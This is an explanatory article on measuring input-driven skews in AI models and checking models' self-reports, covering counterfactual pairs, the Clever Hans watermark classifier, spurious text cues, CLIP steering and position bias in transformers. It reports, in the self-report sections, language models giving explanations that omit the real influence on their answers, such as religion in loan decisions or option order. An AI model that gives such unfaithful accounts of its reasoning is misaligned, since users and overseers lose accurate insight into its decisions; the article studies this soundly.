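# Detecting systematic skews in how AI models process inputs, and whether models can report them

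## What a skew in processing is, and how a report of it can be checked

A skew is a systematic shift in what an AI model computes or outputs, caused by some feature of the input. The feature is often one that should make no difference, such as a watermark in the corner of a photograph, the position of a sentence in a long prompt, or the name at the top of a résumé. Researchers detect a skew by changing the feature and measuring the effect. Many current models also give reasons for their decisions, which researchers can compare with the measured effect.

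In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025, to approve or reject loan applications. Each application came in two versions that differed by a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped between versions, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a reason. In one such pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

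Arcuschin and colleagues call this a bias in the descriptive sense, meaning that the decision shifts systematically with an attribute of the input. Bias in the normative sense means unfairness or discrimination, and measuring a shift is not enough to show that it is unfair or discriminatory. For example, a hiring model that favours Spanish speakers has a skew, but that skew may be appropriate if the job is in Madrid.

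### How a transformer turns text into activations

Most language models today are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update for token i at layer l as

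h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h is the vector, a the attention output and f the feed-forward output. The running total h is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Activations are the numbers that the network computes along the way, at any layer and position.

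The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each position i, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one by comparing a vector derived from i with a vector derived from each candidate. The weights sum to 1. The head then multiplies each candidate's vector by a learned matrix W and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, that is

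head output at i = sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) × x(j) W

The head's output depends on both the attention weights, which determine where it draws from, and W, which determines what it carries over. If W maps one vector to length 0.1 and another to length 5, a weight of 0.9 on the first contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on the second contributes 0.5. Ranking these two vectors by attention weight alone would reverse their order of importance.

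Activations are points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space along which some concept varies. To find one, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property (positive or negative sentiment, for instance) from activations. A linear probe with two classes amounts to a single direction u, and its reading is the distance of the activation along u, written h·u. Directions also permit interventions. Steering adds a multiple of u to the activation while the model runs. Ablation takes the component along u away. Activation patching replaces it with the component from a different input, whose activation is h′:

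patched h = h − (h·u)u + (h′·u)u, with u of length 1

The rest of the activation is unchanged, so a change in the output is evidence that the model used the component along u.

### Skew as a difference between paired inputs

Let c be the feature under test and z a context, meaning a type of input, such as applications from self-employed people. Let f be whatever the researcher measures: 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, say, or a score. For each input x in the context the researcher makes a counterfactual pair, two versions that differ only in c. The skew is the average difference within pairs:

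D(c, z) = average over x in z of [ f(x with c) − f(x without c) ]

When f is a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference between two acceptance rates. Arcuschin and colleagues report this difference as their effect size. The skew is input-dependent if D changes with z.

Suppose a lender's model handles 1,000 applications, and a tester adds a line to each saying that the applicant sings in a choir.

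| Applicants | Number | Approved without the line | Approved with the line | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 900 | 540 (60%) | 540 (60%) | 0 |
| Self-employed | 100 | 40 (40%) | 48 (48%) | 8 points |
| All | 1,000 | 580 (58%) | 588 (58.8%) | 0.8 points |

A tester who computes only the bottom row finds an effect of less than one point and may well attribute it to chance, although the choir adds 8 points for self-employed applicants. If some other group lost what the self-employed gained, the overall figure could be exactly 0. The effect within a single context can also be zero even when the feature changes decisions, because twenty approvals that turn into rejections cancel twenty rejections that turn into approvals. The statistical test that Arcuschin and colleagues use would miss such a case too, because it flags a feature only when flips in one direction significantly outnumber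 flips in the other. The formula also separates only the contexts that the tester thought to distinguish. If the tester had sorted applicants by age, nothing in the table would have shown that self-employment mattered.

A skew of this sort can be seen only by comparing responses to related inputs. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to shift their answers towards the user's stated beliefs. Each sycophantic answer may look coherent alone. They describe sycophancy as a failure of invariance. If g is an edit to the input x that should not matter, a well-behaved model f satisfies f(g(x)) = f(x), and D measures how far, on average, a model departs from this equality.

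A weakness of the method is that the edit should change only c, which is hard to do in natural language. The software that Arcuschin and colleagues used to write variations sometimes produced unlikely people, such as an applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, and a model might react to the oddity rather than to the religion. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma can change a model's answer, and that the same input can yield different outputs on different runs. Averaging over many pairs reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove the effect of an edit that always makes the text slightly strange. To account for that effect, the tester needs a comparison edit that is equally strange but leaves c unchanged.

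The quantity f can also be something inside the model, such as the reading h·u along a direction u. D then measures a skew in processing, which may or may not affect the output.

### Attention, encoding and causal effect

Saying that a model's processing "concentrates" on part of its input could mean that the attention weights are high there, that the activations encode that part in a way a probe can read, or that changing that part changes the output. D is computed on outputs and measures only this last, causal effect. Evidence about attention or encoding does not substitute for it.

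A model can give an input position a large attention weight even though that position has little effect on its output, and the reverse can also happen. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained two-layer transformers to sort elliptic curves, a family of equations, into two classes from a list of 128 numbers per curve. He then ran a model on a curve of one class, replaced the activations at one position at a time with those from a curve of the other class, and measured what fraction of the gap between the two outputs each patch closed. Position 11 had a weight of 0.101 in the attention head he compared with these results, but a patch effect below 0.01. Position 31 had a weight below 0.01 but the largest patch effect, 0.034. These effects are small, and the comparison sets one head's weights against the whole model's behaviour. The attention weights correctly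 showed that prime-numbered positions mattered, and position 13 ranked near the top on both measures, but the weights did not correctly show which primes mattered most.

Doubts of this kind about language models go back at least to 2019. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts, Jain and Wallace found attention patterns that differed greatly from the learned ones but gave identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little, while removing barely attended ones sometimes ruined the result. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the debate that followed over whether attention is enough to explain a model. Newer designs have the same problem with other kinds of weight. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) examined a transformer variant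 in which learned weights determine how much each layer draws on earlier results. In the feed-forward parts, the original token vectors received less than half the weight of the most heavily weighted source, yet removing them lowered the log probability of the right answer about five times as much as removing that source did.

A model's activations can also encode information that has little effect on its answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, when the prompt told the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that splits an activation into many rarely active components, or features. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them, and separately by how sensitive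 the model's answer was to them. Two features appeared in both top-16 lists. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped the answer on 13% of statements when 16 were removed and 27% when 54 were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped the answer on 6%, and removing random features flipped it on 1%.

The contrast is weaker than those figures suggest. When the team ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%, so the probe-only features also had some effect. The result also comes from only one model on one task. Still, it is enough to show that a successful probe for gender, for example, does not establish how much the model uses gender in its decision.

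Interventions are better evidence, but they can also be misleading. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) studied a common method, zeroing one attention head in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and measuring the drop in performance. According to the paper, neither a drop nor the absence of one is enough to support a causal claim. Such a claim also requires similar heads as controls, a performance measure that has room to change, and data that wasn't used to choose the head. Ferrando and colleagues note that zeroing a component can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use. Later components also sometimes compensate for the loss, so a component that normally contributes to performance can seem to have no effect.

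### Two tests of a self-report

A self-report is anything a model says about its own processing. It may appear in the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer), in an explanation the model gives afterwards, or in its answer to a direct question about its habits or present state, such as how much weight it puts on income. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) distinguish chains of reasoning, lists of the words that mattered, and counterfactual claims, such as the claim that a review would have counted as positive if it had said "great" instead of "boring". Counterfactual claims are the easiest to check, because one can make the substitution and run the model again.

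An explanation can influence a model's answer only if the model writes it before the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that merely asking for an explanation can change how accurately a model predicts.

One test is whether the report matches the measured influence. For a chain of thought, Arcuschin and colleagues use the verbalization rate, which is the share of responses affected by the feature that cite it as a reason. Repeating the feature while summarising the application does not count. For a direct question, the comparison can be numerical. If the invented lender's model's answer is that choir membership plays no part in its decisions, that answer agrees with D for salaried applicants but is off by 8 points for the self-employed. General statements are therefore hard to grade when a skew depends on the input, and a fair check needs D for the context that the statement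 is about.

A report can pass this test and still contain nothing from inside the model. Suppose the lender's model says that income moved its decision. That may be true, and anybody who has read a loan application would have guessed it. Privileged access means information about a model's own states that an equally informed outsider could not recover, from the input or otherwise. The test for it is a contest: give an outside predictor the same evidence and see whether the model does any better. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a task in which models had to predict labels that experimenters had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so success at the task had not required privileged access. (Singh and colleagues also hold that introspection proper takes more than privileged access,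 which is a matter of dispute.)

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. But when a model writes an explanation, its attention heads draw on activations at earlier positions, including those that produced the answer, so traces of the earlier processing are available to it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given report uses these traces.

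A report's accuracy cannot be judged by how convincing it sounds. Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. In one of their examples, a model judges whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. With the options in one order, it picks "plausible" and explains that throw-ins are common in football. With the options swapped, it picks "implausible" and explains that midfielders like Silva do not usually take them. Neither explanation mentions the order of the options, and a reader who saw only one would accept it without knowing that the model had also justified the opposite answer. A single pair is weak evidence that the order changed the answer, though, because the answer might have varied between runs anyway.

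Models can easily produce plausible explanations. Agarwal and colleagues attribute their human-sounding explanations to training on a vast amount of human writing and then on human ratings of the models' answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that researchers mostly score plausibility by asking people or by comparing the text with explanations that people wrote. Neither method involves examining the model. A plausible report may therefore name the wrong influence, or name the right one by making the same guess an outsider would.

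Tests of faithfulness can also be unreliable. A common test deletes the words identified as decisive in an explanation and checks whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that models sometimes still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is gone, and that the damaged text can cause a refusal or some other reaction unrelated to the explanation. They accept that an unchanged answer counts against an explanation that cited the deleted words. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the damage to the text might have caused it. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, ran consistency checks on several types of explanation and found that faithfulness depended on the type, the model and the task, so a good result for one combination is weak evidence about another.

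## Image classifiers that relied on a watermark

Hidden skews became widely known through an image classifier that gives no explanations. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Researchers had used the collection for years to compare programs that recognise horses, boats, cars and other objects. One classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and feeds them to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60% respectively.

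The Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on a copyright tag to recognize horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried one near the bottom edge, because they came from the same horse-themed website. The tag appeared in both the training and the test pictures, so relying on it raised the test score, and nobody noticed the problem for almost a decade.

The paper's title refers to Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to slight facial expressions of the people asking, and he failed when he could not see a face. Researchers now use the term "Clever Hans behaviour" when a model gets right answers from a cue that does not justify them.

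### From a score back to the pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). A classifier computes a score f(x) for "horse", and LRP divides that score among the pixels p of the picture so that the shares add up to it:

sum over p of R(p) = f(x)

The calculation runs backwards through the network. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the score. Each neuron j then hands its relevance down to the neurons i in the layer below, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its activation:

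R(i) = sum over j of [ z(i, j) / (sum over all i′ of z(i′, j)) ] × R(j)

Here z(i, j) is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically the activation of i times the weight of the connection. If a neuron with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons in the layer below, those neurons get relevance 4 and 2. If a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of its shares from each. At the input layer every pixel has a relevance score, and colouring the pixels by score gives a heatmap. For the Fisher vector classifier, the last step spreads relevance evenly over each image patch, which makes its heatmaps coarser.

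In horse pictures, the neural network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was mostly on the lower left corner, where the tag was.

Many rules can divide a score into shares that add up to it, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different ones for different models and layers. A heatmap is therefore good reason to suspect that a model relies on a cue, but it doesn't show what happens when the cue is added or removed. To test this, they edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse, which it had not done without the tag.

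These are counterfactual pairs, and the effect in both directions makes the reliance hard to doubt. But they show the effect only on individual pictures, and estimating an average effect would require many such pairs. The skew also depended on the input, since most horse pictures had no tag. On some of those, the classifier relied on the hurdles of show-jumping courses instead.

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models partly to design. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate statistics for eight areas of the picture, so it can easily pick up a cue that is always in the same corner. The neural network had also been trained earlier on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection with related classes such as zebras.

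### Clustering the heatmaps

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person may not notice a pattern that only some of them share. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which the same paper introduced, sorts them automatically. The software computes a heatmap for every picture in a class and shrinks it, in this case to a grid of 20 by 20. It then links each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. Let W be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and G the diagonal matrix of the number of links that each heatmap has. In its simplest form, the method computes the eigenvalues of

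L = G − W

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Groups in real data usually have some links, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump to larger values. An ordinary clustering algorithm assigns the heatmaps to groups, and a person inspects the groups.

This gave four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures: a horse with its rider, hurdles and similar surroundings, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves did not isolate the tagged pictures, because the tag covers few pixels and the photographs grouped by colour and scene.

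The team already knew about the tag, so this result only confirmed that SpRAy could recover it. The aeroplane pictures are better evidence, because there SpRAy found a shortcut that the team had missed when looking through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The neural network accepts only square pictures, and the software had filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels, which for aeroplanes were usually plain blue sky. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane pictures whose relevance lay on this padding. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which showed that the network used a shortcut even though it had not relied on the horse tag.

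SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it is presumably worse at finding cues whose position varies from image to image. A person still has to decide whether a group of heatmaps reflects a shortcut or a sensible strategy.

### Heatmaps when nobody suspects the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heatmaps would help an engineer who did not know what to look for. They planted cues in the training data so they would know what the heatmaps should reveal. In one set of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every picture from the pre-puberty group. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and dog breeds.

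They confirmed each model's reliance on the cue by running the tag-on-a-car test over a whole dataset. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the class in question, added the cue, and measured how often the model switched to that class. This rate is the spurious score. A model that scored above 85% counted as spurious, and one that stayed below 10% for every cue and class counted as normal.

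The team tried four heatmap methods, all based on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. They compared heatmaps using a similarity index on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. On tagged hand X-rays, the spurious model's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag, so the methods can show a visible cue when someone checks a picture that contains it. But the normal model's heatmaps for tagged pictures also scored 0.46 to 0.61 against that ideal map, even though this model did not use the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. For the blurred background, the methods worked poorly even when the team knew about the blur.

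To simulate an unsuspected cue, the researchers compared the two models' heatmaps on pictures without the tag. High similarity would mean that nothing looked wrong. One method scored 0.75, but the other three scored only 0.35 to 0.39, a considerable difference on the paper's own scale. The conclusion that the methods give no warning therefore also assumes that an engineer could not tell from such a difference that a tag was to blame. That seems right, since an engineer usually has one model and no sound copy to compare it with.

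A study with 200 participants supports it. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw heatmaps. Others saw the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept for which the user supplies example pictures. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warned of possible cues | Spurious model, warned of possible cues |
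|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any explanation were somewhat more cautious about the spurious model than people who saw none, but no group rejected it. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. TCAV requires users to name the concept first, so they can use it to check a concept they already suspect.

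*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing methods of different types. The negative result from Adebayo and colleagues is also limited in scope. They did not test LRP or the clustering of heatmaps, and their simulation withheld every picture that contained the cue, whereas PASCAL VOC included the tagged pictures. The aeroplane padding is consistent with both papers, because people who inspected heatmaps missed it and an analysis of the whole dataset found it.

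Researchers can also search for unsuspected cues by examining the features a network has learned. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) took the five most important features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a network whose training makes its features easier to interpret. People looked at the pictures that activated each feature most and judged whether the feature was part of the object. They marked 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious, such as water for otters. All 89 models the team tested were less accurate overall on pictures where these cues were weak. This is only a correlation, since an otter on land may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the class, so the same flower feature is legitimate for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies.

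### Finding and testing cues in text

When the input is text rather than an image, a cue can often be written as a rule that a computer can check. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built an automated search on this idea in *UNMASK*. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two text models from the late 2010s, after training them on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

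A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One pattern is that the second sentence contains a negation. The software repairs faulty code, merges duplicates, and keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. This reduced 625 candidates to 10.

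A pattern can be associated with a label in the data without the model using it. UNMASK therefore checks examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the one associated with it, such as a pair that contains a negation but is not a contradiction. If the model predicts "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on pairs without a negation, it may be relying on the negation. All ten patterns passed this screen on both models.

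The decisive step is a counterfactual edit, in which GPT-4o rewrites the pair to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer the same. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The effect, Δp, is the average change in the probability the classifier assigns to the associated label. It equals the skew D with its sign reversed, because the edit removes the pattern.

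Nine of the ten patterns passed on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Removing the overlap between sentences that shared more than two words lowered the probability of "implies" by 15 percentage points, and removing negations lowered "contradiction" by 7.9. Three patterns that affected BERT had no detectable effect on RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same data.

The pattern with the strongest association in the data has "always" or a similar word in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that models do not necessarily rely on a strong association. However, they also list an average shift of 7.4 points for this pattern, nearly as large as for negation. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

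As a control, they ran the search on film reviews, where words like "awful" correlate with the label because they express the sentiment. None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect. Each edit had to preserve the sentiment, so this result means the classifier did not depend on those particular words.

The edits are imperfect. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 preserved the right answer, and rewriting a sentence until it shares at most two words with another changes much else about it. When several patterns occur together, the software removes them together, so Δp is an upper bound on the effect of each. The procedure cannot detect shortcuts that no short rule can express, such as topic or style. It also does not determine which patterns are spurious. In toxic comment detection, the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot", which are arguably a good reason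 to call a comment toxic.

### Suppressing a cue inside a vision model

More recently, researchers have intervened on vision models' activations instead of their inputs. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, converts pictures and captions into vectors and classifies a picture by the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Like the classifier that relied on the horse tag, CLIP can be misled by text in a picture. If someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, CLIP may classify it as a tiger.

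In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of CLIP's image encoder. They found features for written text, land and water backgrounds, and blond hair. Suppressing the relevant features while CLIP processed a picture made the model more resistant to misleading text, better at telling waterbirds from landbirds on unusual backgrounds, and better at classifying gender independently of hair colour. Suppression worked best in the middle layers, and it defended against misleading text better than earlier methods.

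The improvement is causal evidence that CLIP had been using these features. But the unwanted cue was known beforehand in all three tasks. An autoencoder learns features without being told what to find, so it may well contain features for cues nobody suspects, but someone still has to identify them. Most features also have little measurable effect on their own. In a sample of 12,000 from a late layer, only 1,322 shifted CLIP's output strongly towards particular concepts when the team amplified them. Joseph and colleagues note that the others might act only in combination, or represent something their test vocabulary had no word for.

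None of these models can explain its own decisions. The horse classifier outputs a score for each class, the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers output probabilities for fixed labels, and CLIP only compares a picture with captions a person supplies. So all the evidence about their skews comes from outside measurement.

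## Long prompts whose middle is underused

Unlike the image classifiers, a language model can report which passages of a prompt it used for an answer. Checking that report requires knowing which passages affected the answer. A passage's effect depends partly on its position, because many language models use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than the same information in the middle.

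Liu and colleagues described this effect in 2023 and called it "lost in the middle". According to Chowdhury's *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), they gave models a question and several documents, and varied the position of the relevant one. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, and GPT-3.5 and Claude both did much worse when the relevant document was in the middle. Two prompts with the same documents in a different order form a counterfactual pair, so the difference in accuracy is a skew in the sense of D. Moving one document also shifts others, which could itself affect accuracy, but averaging over many sets of documents should remove most of that problem.

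The shape of the curve varies across studies. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) summarises several from 2025. Menschikov and colleagues found that the preferred position differs between models. Veseli and colleagues found that the beginning had its greatest advantage when the relevant content lay in the first half of the model's context window, while the end had the advantage for longer inputs. Cuconasu and colleagues found only a marginal effect in realistic document search, where position affects distracting passages as well as relevant ones. Accuracy therefore reflects the task and the prompt's length as well as any preference inside the model.

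Other researchers measure influence directly by computing gradients for tokens instead of pixels. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ten open models, the newest from 2025. In texts of 256 tokens, tokens near either end generally had more influence on the next-token prediction than those in the middle. Both peaks remained at 2,048 tokens, though their prominence varied between models. These prompts are short and the models are not the strongest available, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in the leading systems of late 2026.

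### Attention sinks and causal masking

Part of the explanation involves attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in the prompt, that receive a very large attention weight whether or not they are relevant. Xiao and colleagues described them in 2023. A head computes its weights with softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total, so the weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to that head. A common explanation for sinks is that models learn to put the surplus weight on the first token.

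*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a structural explanation instead. Most language models use causal masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every later token can therefore draw on the first one, both directly and through the tokens in between.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the vector at the third position is an equal mix of all three tokens. The second layer averages the vectors at all three positions. The first is still pure token 1 and the second is half token 1, so the shares at the third position become 61% token 1, 28% token 2 and 11% token 3. After a third layer they are 79%, 18% and 4%, and these shares are the same whatever the tokens contain.

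Chowdhury's paper contains a formula for long prompts. Let x be the relative position of a token, from just above 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, and let ρ(x) be its influence on the final position relative to the average. With one layer of even attention, ρ is 1 everywhere. When the analysis adds a layer, each position z divides its influence equally among all positions up to z, so position x collects a contribution proportional to 1/z from every later z:

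new ρ(x) = integral from x to 1 of ρ(z)/z dz

Applying this once to ρ = 1 gives ln(1/x), and applying it again gives half the square of ln(1/x). For H layers the result is

ρ(x) = (1/(H−1)!) × (ln 1/x)^(H−1)

| Layers H | ρ at x = 0.1 | ρ at x = 0.5 | ρ at x = 0.9 | Influence of the first tenth of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 33% |
| 3 | 2.65 | 0.24 | 0.006 | 60% |

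With only three layers, compared with dozens in current models, a token 10% of the way through the prompt has more than ten times the influence of one halfway through, and a token near the end has almost none.

Wu and colleagues prove a similar result without the strong assumption that attention is spread evenly. They assume a network made only of attention layers, with limits on how large its weight matrices can grow. Softmax then gives every permitted position some weight, so each layer transfers at least a small share of the other tokens' influence to the first token. The first token keeps that influence because it can attend only to itself. As the number of layers increases, its share of the influence approaches 100%, whatever the text is about.

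This agrees with several observations about sinks. When a mask restricts each token to a window of recent positions, sinks still appear on the first token of the whole text, not on the first token of each window. When a mask lets all tokens attend to a shared prefix, every token in it becomes a sink. In both cases, the theorem predicts that influence should concentrate exactly where the sinks appear. Sinks also weaken when softmax is replaced with a function that can output zero. The agreement is indirect, because a sink is a large weight within one layer, while the theorem concerns the accumulated effect of all layers.

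Models also need information about word order, and the usual methods for supplying it favour recent tokens. ALiBi, the simplest of them, subtracts m times the distance between two tokens from their attention score. Within one layer, attention then falls with distance. Over t layers, though, the distance at which a token has the most influence is roughly

t / (e^m − 1)

With m = 0.5, the peak lies about 15 tokens back after 10 layers and 46 tokens back after 30. A larger m moves the peak towards the end of the prompt, and more layers move it towards the beginning. RoPE, a method that rotates the vectors before comparing them, has a similar but much weaker effect.

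### Residual connections and the end of the prompt

In trained models, influence does not collapse onto the first token, and Wu and colleagues left this discrepancy as an open problem. Their theorem leaves out residual connections, the additions that form the residual stream. To include them, let a layer take a share α from attention and keep a share 1 − α of what was there. The three-token example then changes as follows, with α = 0.5 in the right-hand column:

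| Layers | Shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3, attention only | Shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3, with residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |
| 10 | 99.8%, 0.2%, 0.0% | 90%, 8%, 2% |

With two or three layers, the middle token has the smallest share. The residual connection increases the last token's share and the causal mask increases the first token's, while the middle token gains less from each. By ten layers, the first token dominates again.

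In Chowdhury's general version, the last token of a model with H layers keeps a share (1 − α)^H of the influence through the residual connections alone, and the rest is a weighted sum of the curves for 1 to H attention layers. The derivation assumes random weights, even attention and the same α in every layer, and it leaves out the feed-forward parts and the normalisation between layers. The result is very sensitive to α. In a model with 24 layers, the last token keeps 29% of the influence through the residual connections when α is 0.05, but less than a ten-millionth when α is 0.5.

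Because the formula assumes random weights, it can be tested on an untrained model. Chowdhury initialised Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, and measured the influence of each position in prompts of 2,048 tokens. The measured curve was U-shaped, and its ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the formula's ranking. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, so RoPE's recency preference cannot explain the U-shape before training.

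After training, the same model still had a U-shaped curve, and the ratio between its peak and its lowest point had risen from about 100 to about 1,000. Training also added sharp local peaks. When the prompts consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, these peaks fell at the boundaries between excerpts, so the model had also learned to respond to changes of content. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training does not overcome the architectural disadvantage of the middle, but bases this on a single small model and explicitly does not claim that the measure of influence also measures retrieval accuracy.

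Herasimchyk and colleagues object that a constant α cannot describe deep models. It produces a curve that declines from the beginning and then a spike at the very last token, whereas real models show a broad rise over recent tokens. And if the number of layers grows while α stays fixed, everything still collapses onto the first token, as in the last row of the table. They let the attention share λ differ from layer to layer and describe each layer by the matrix

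R = (1 − λ) I + λ A

where I stands for each position keeping its own vector, and row i of A contains the shares that position i draws from the others. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives the influence of every input position on the last one. They prove that the total of the λ values decides what happens in an infinitely deep model: if the total is finite, later tokens retain some influence, and if it is infinite, the first token takes everything.

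In a real model they estimate λ from the lengths of vectors:

λ = (length after the layer + length of the attention output − length before the layer) / (2 × length after the layer)

If the residual stream has length 10, the attention output has length 2, and their sum has length 11, then λ is 3/22, or about 0.14.

The team compared the predicted curves with the measured influence in 30 settings (ten models, each on three collections of text). They scored each prediction by the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured curve, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The average score was 0.09, compared with 0.62 when the prediction left out residual connections and 0.60 when it fixed λ at one half. In a prompt of 256 tokens, these are errors of about 23, 158 and 153 positions. An average error of 23 positions is not negligible, but the measurement is also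 uncertain. Curves measured by blanking out one token at a time differed by 0.06 from those measured with gradients.

In longer prompts of 2,048 tokens, the method was still the most accurate for every model, but it only slightly outperformed a fixed λ of one half for two of the ALiBi models, MPT-7B (0.18 against 0.16) and BLOOM-7B1 (0.15 against 0.14).

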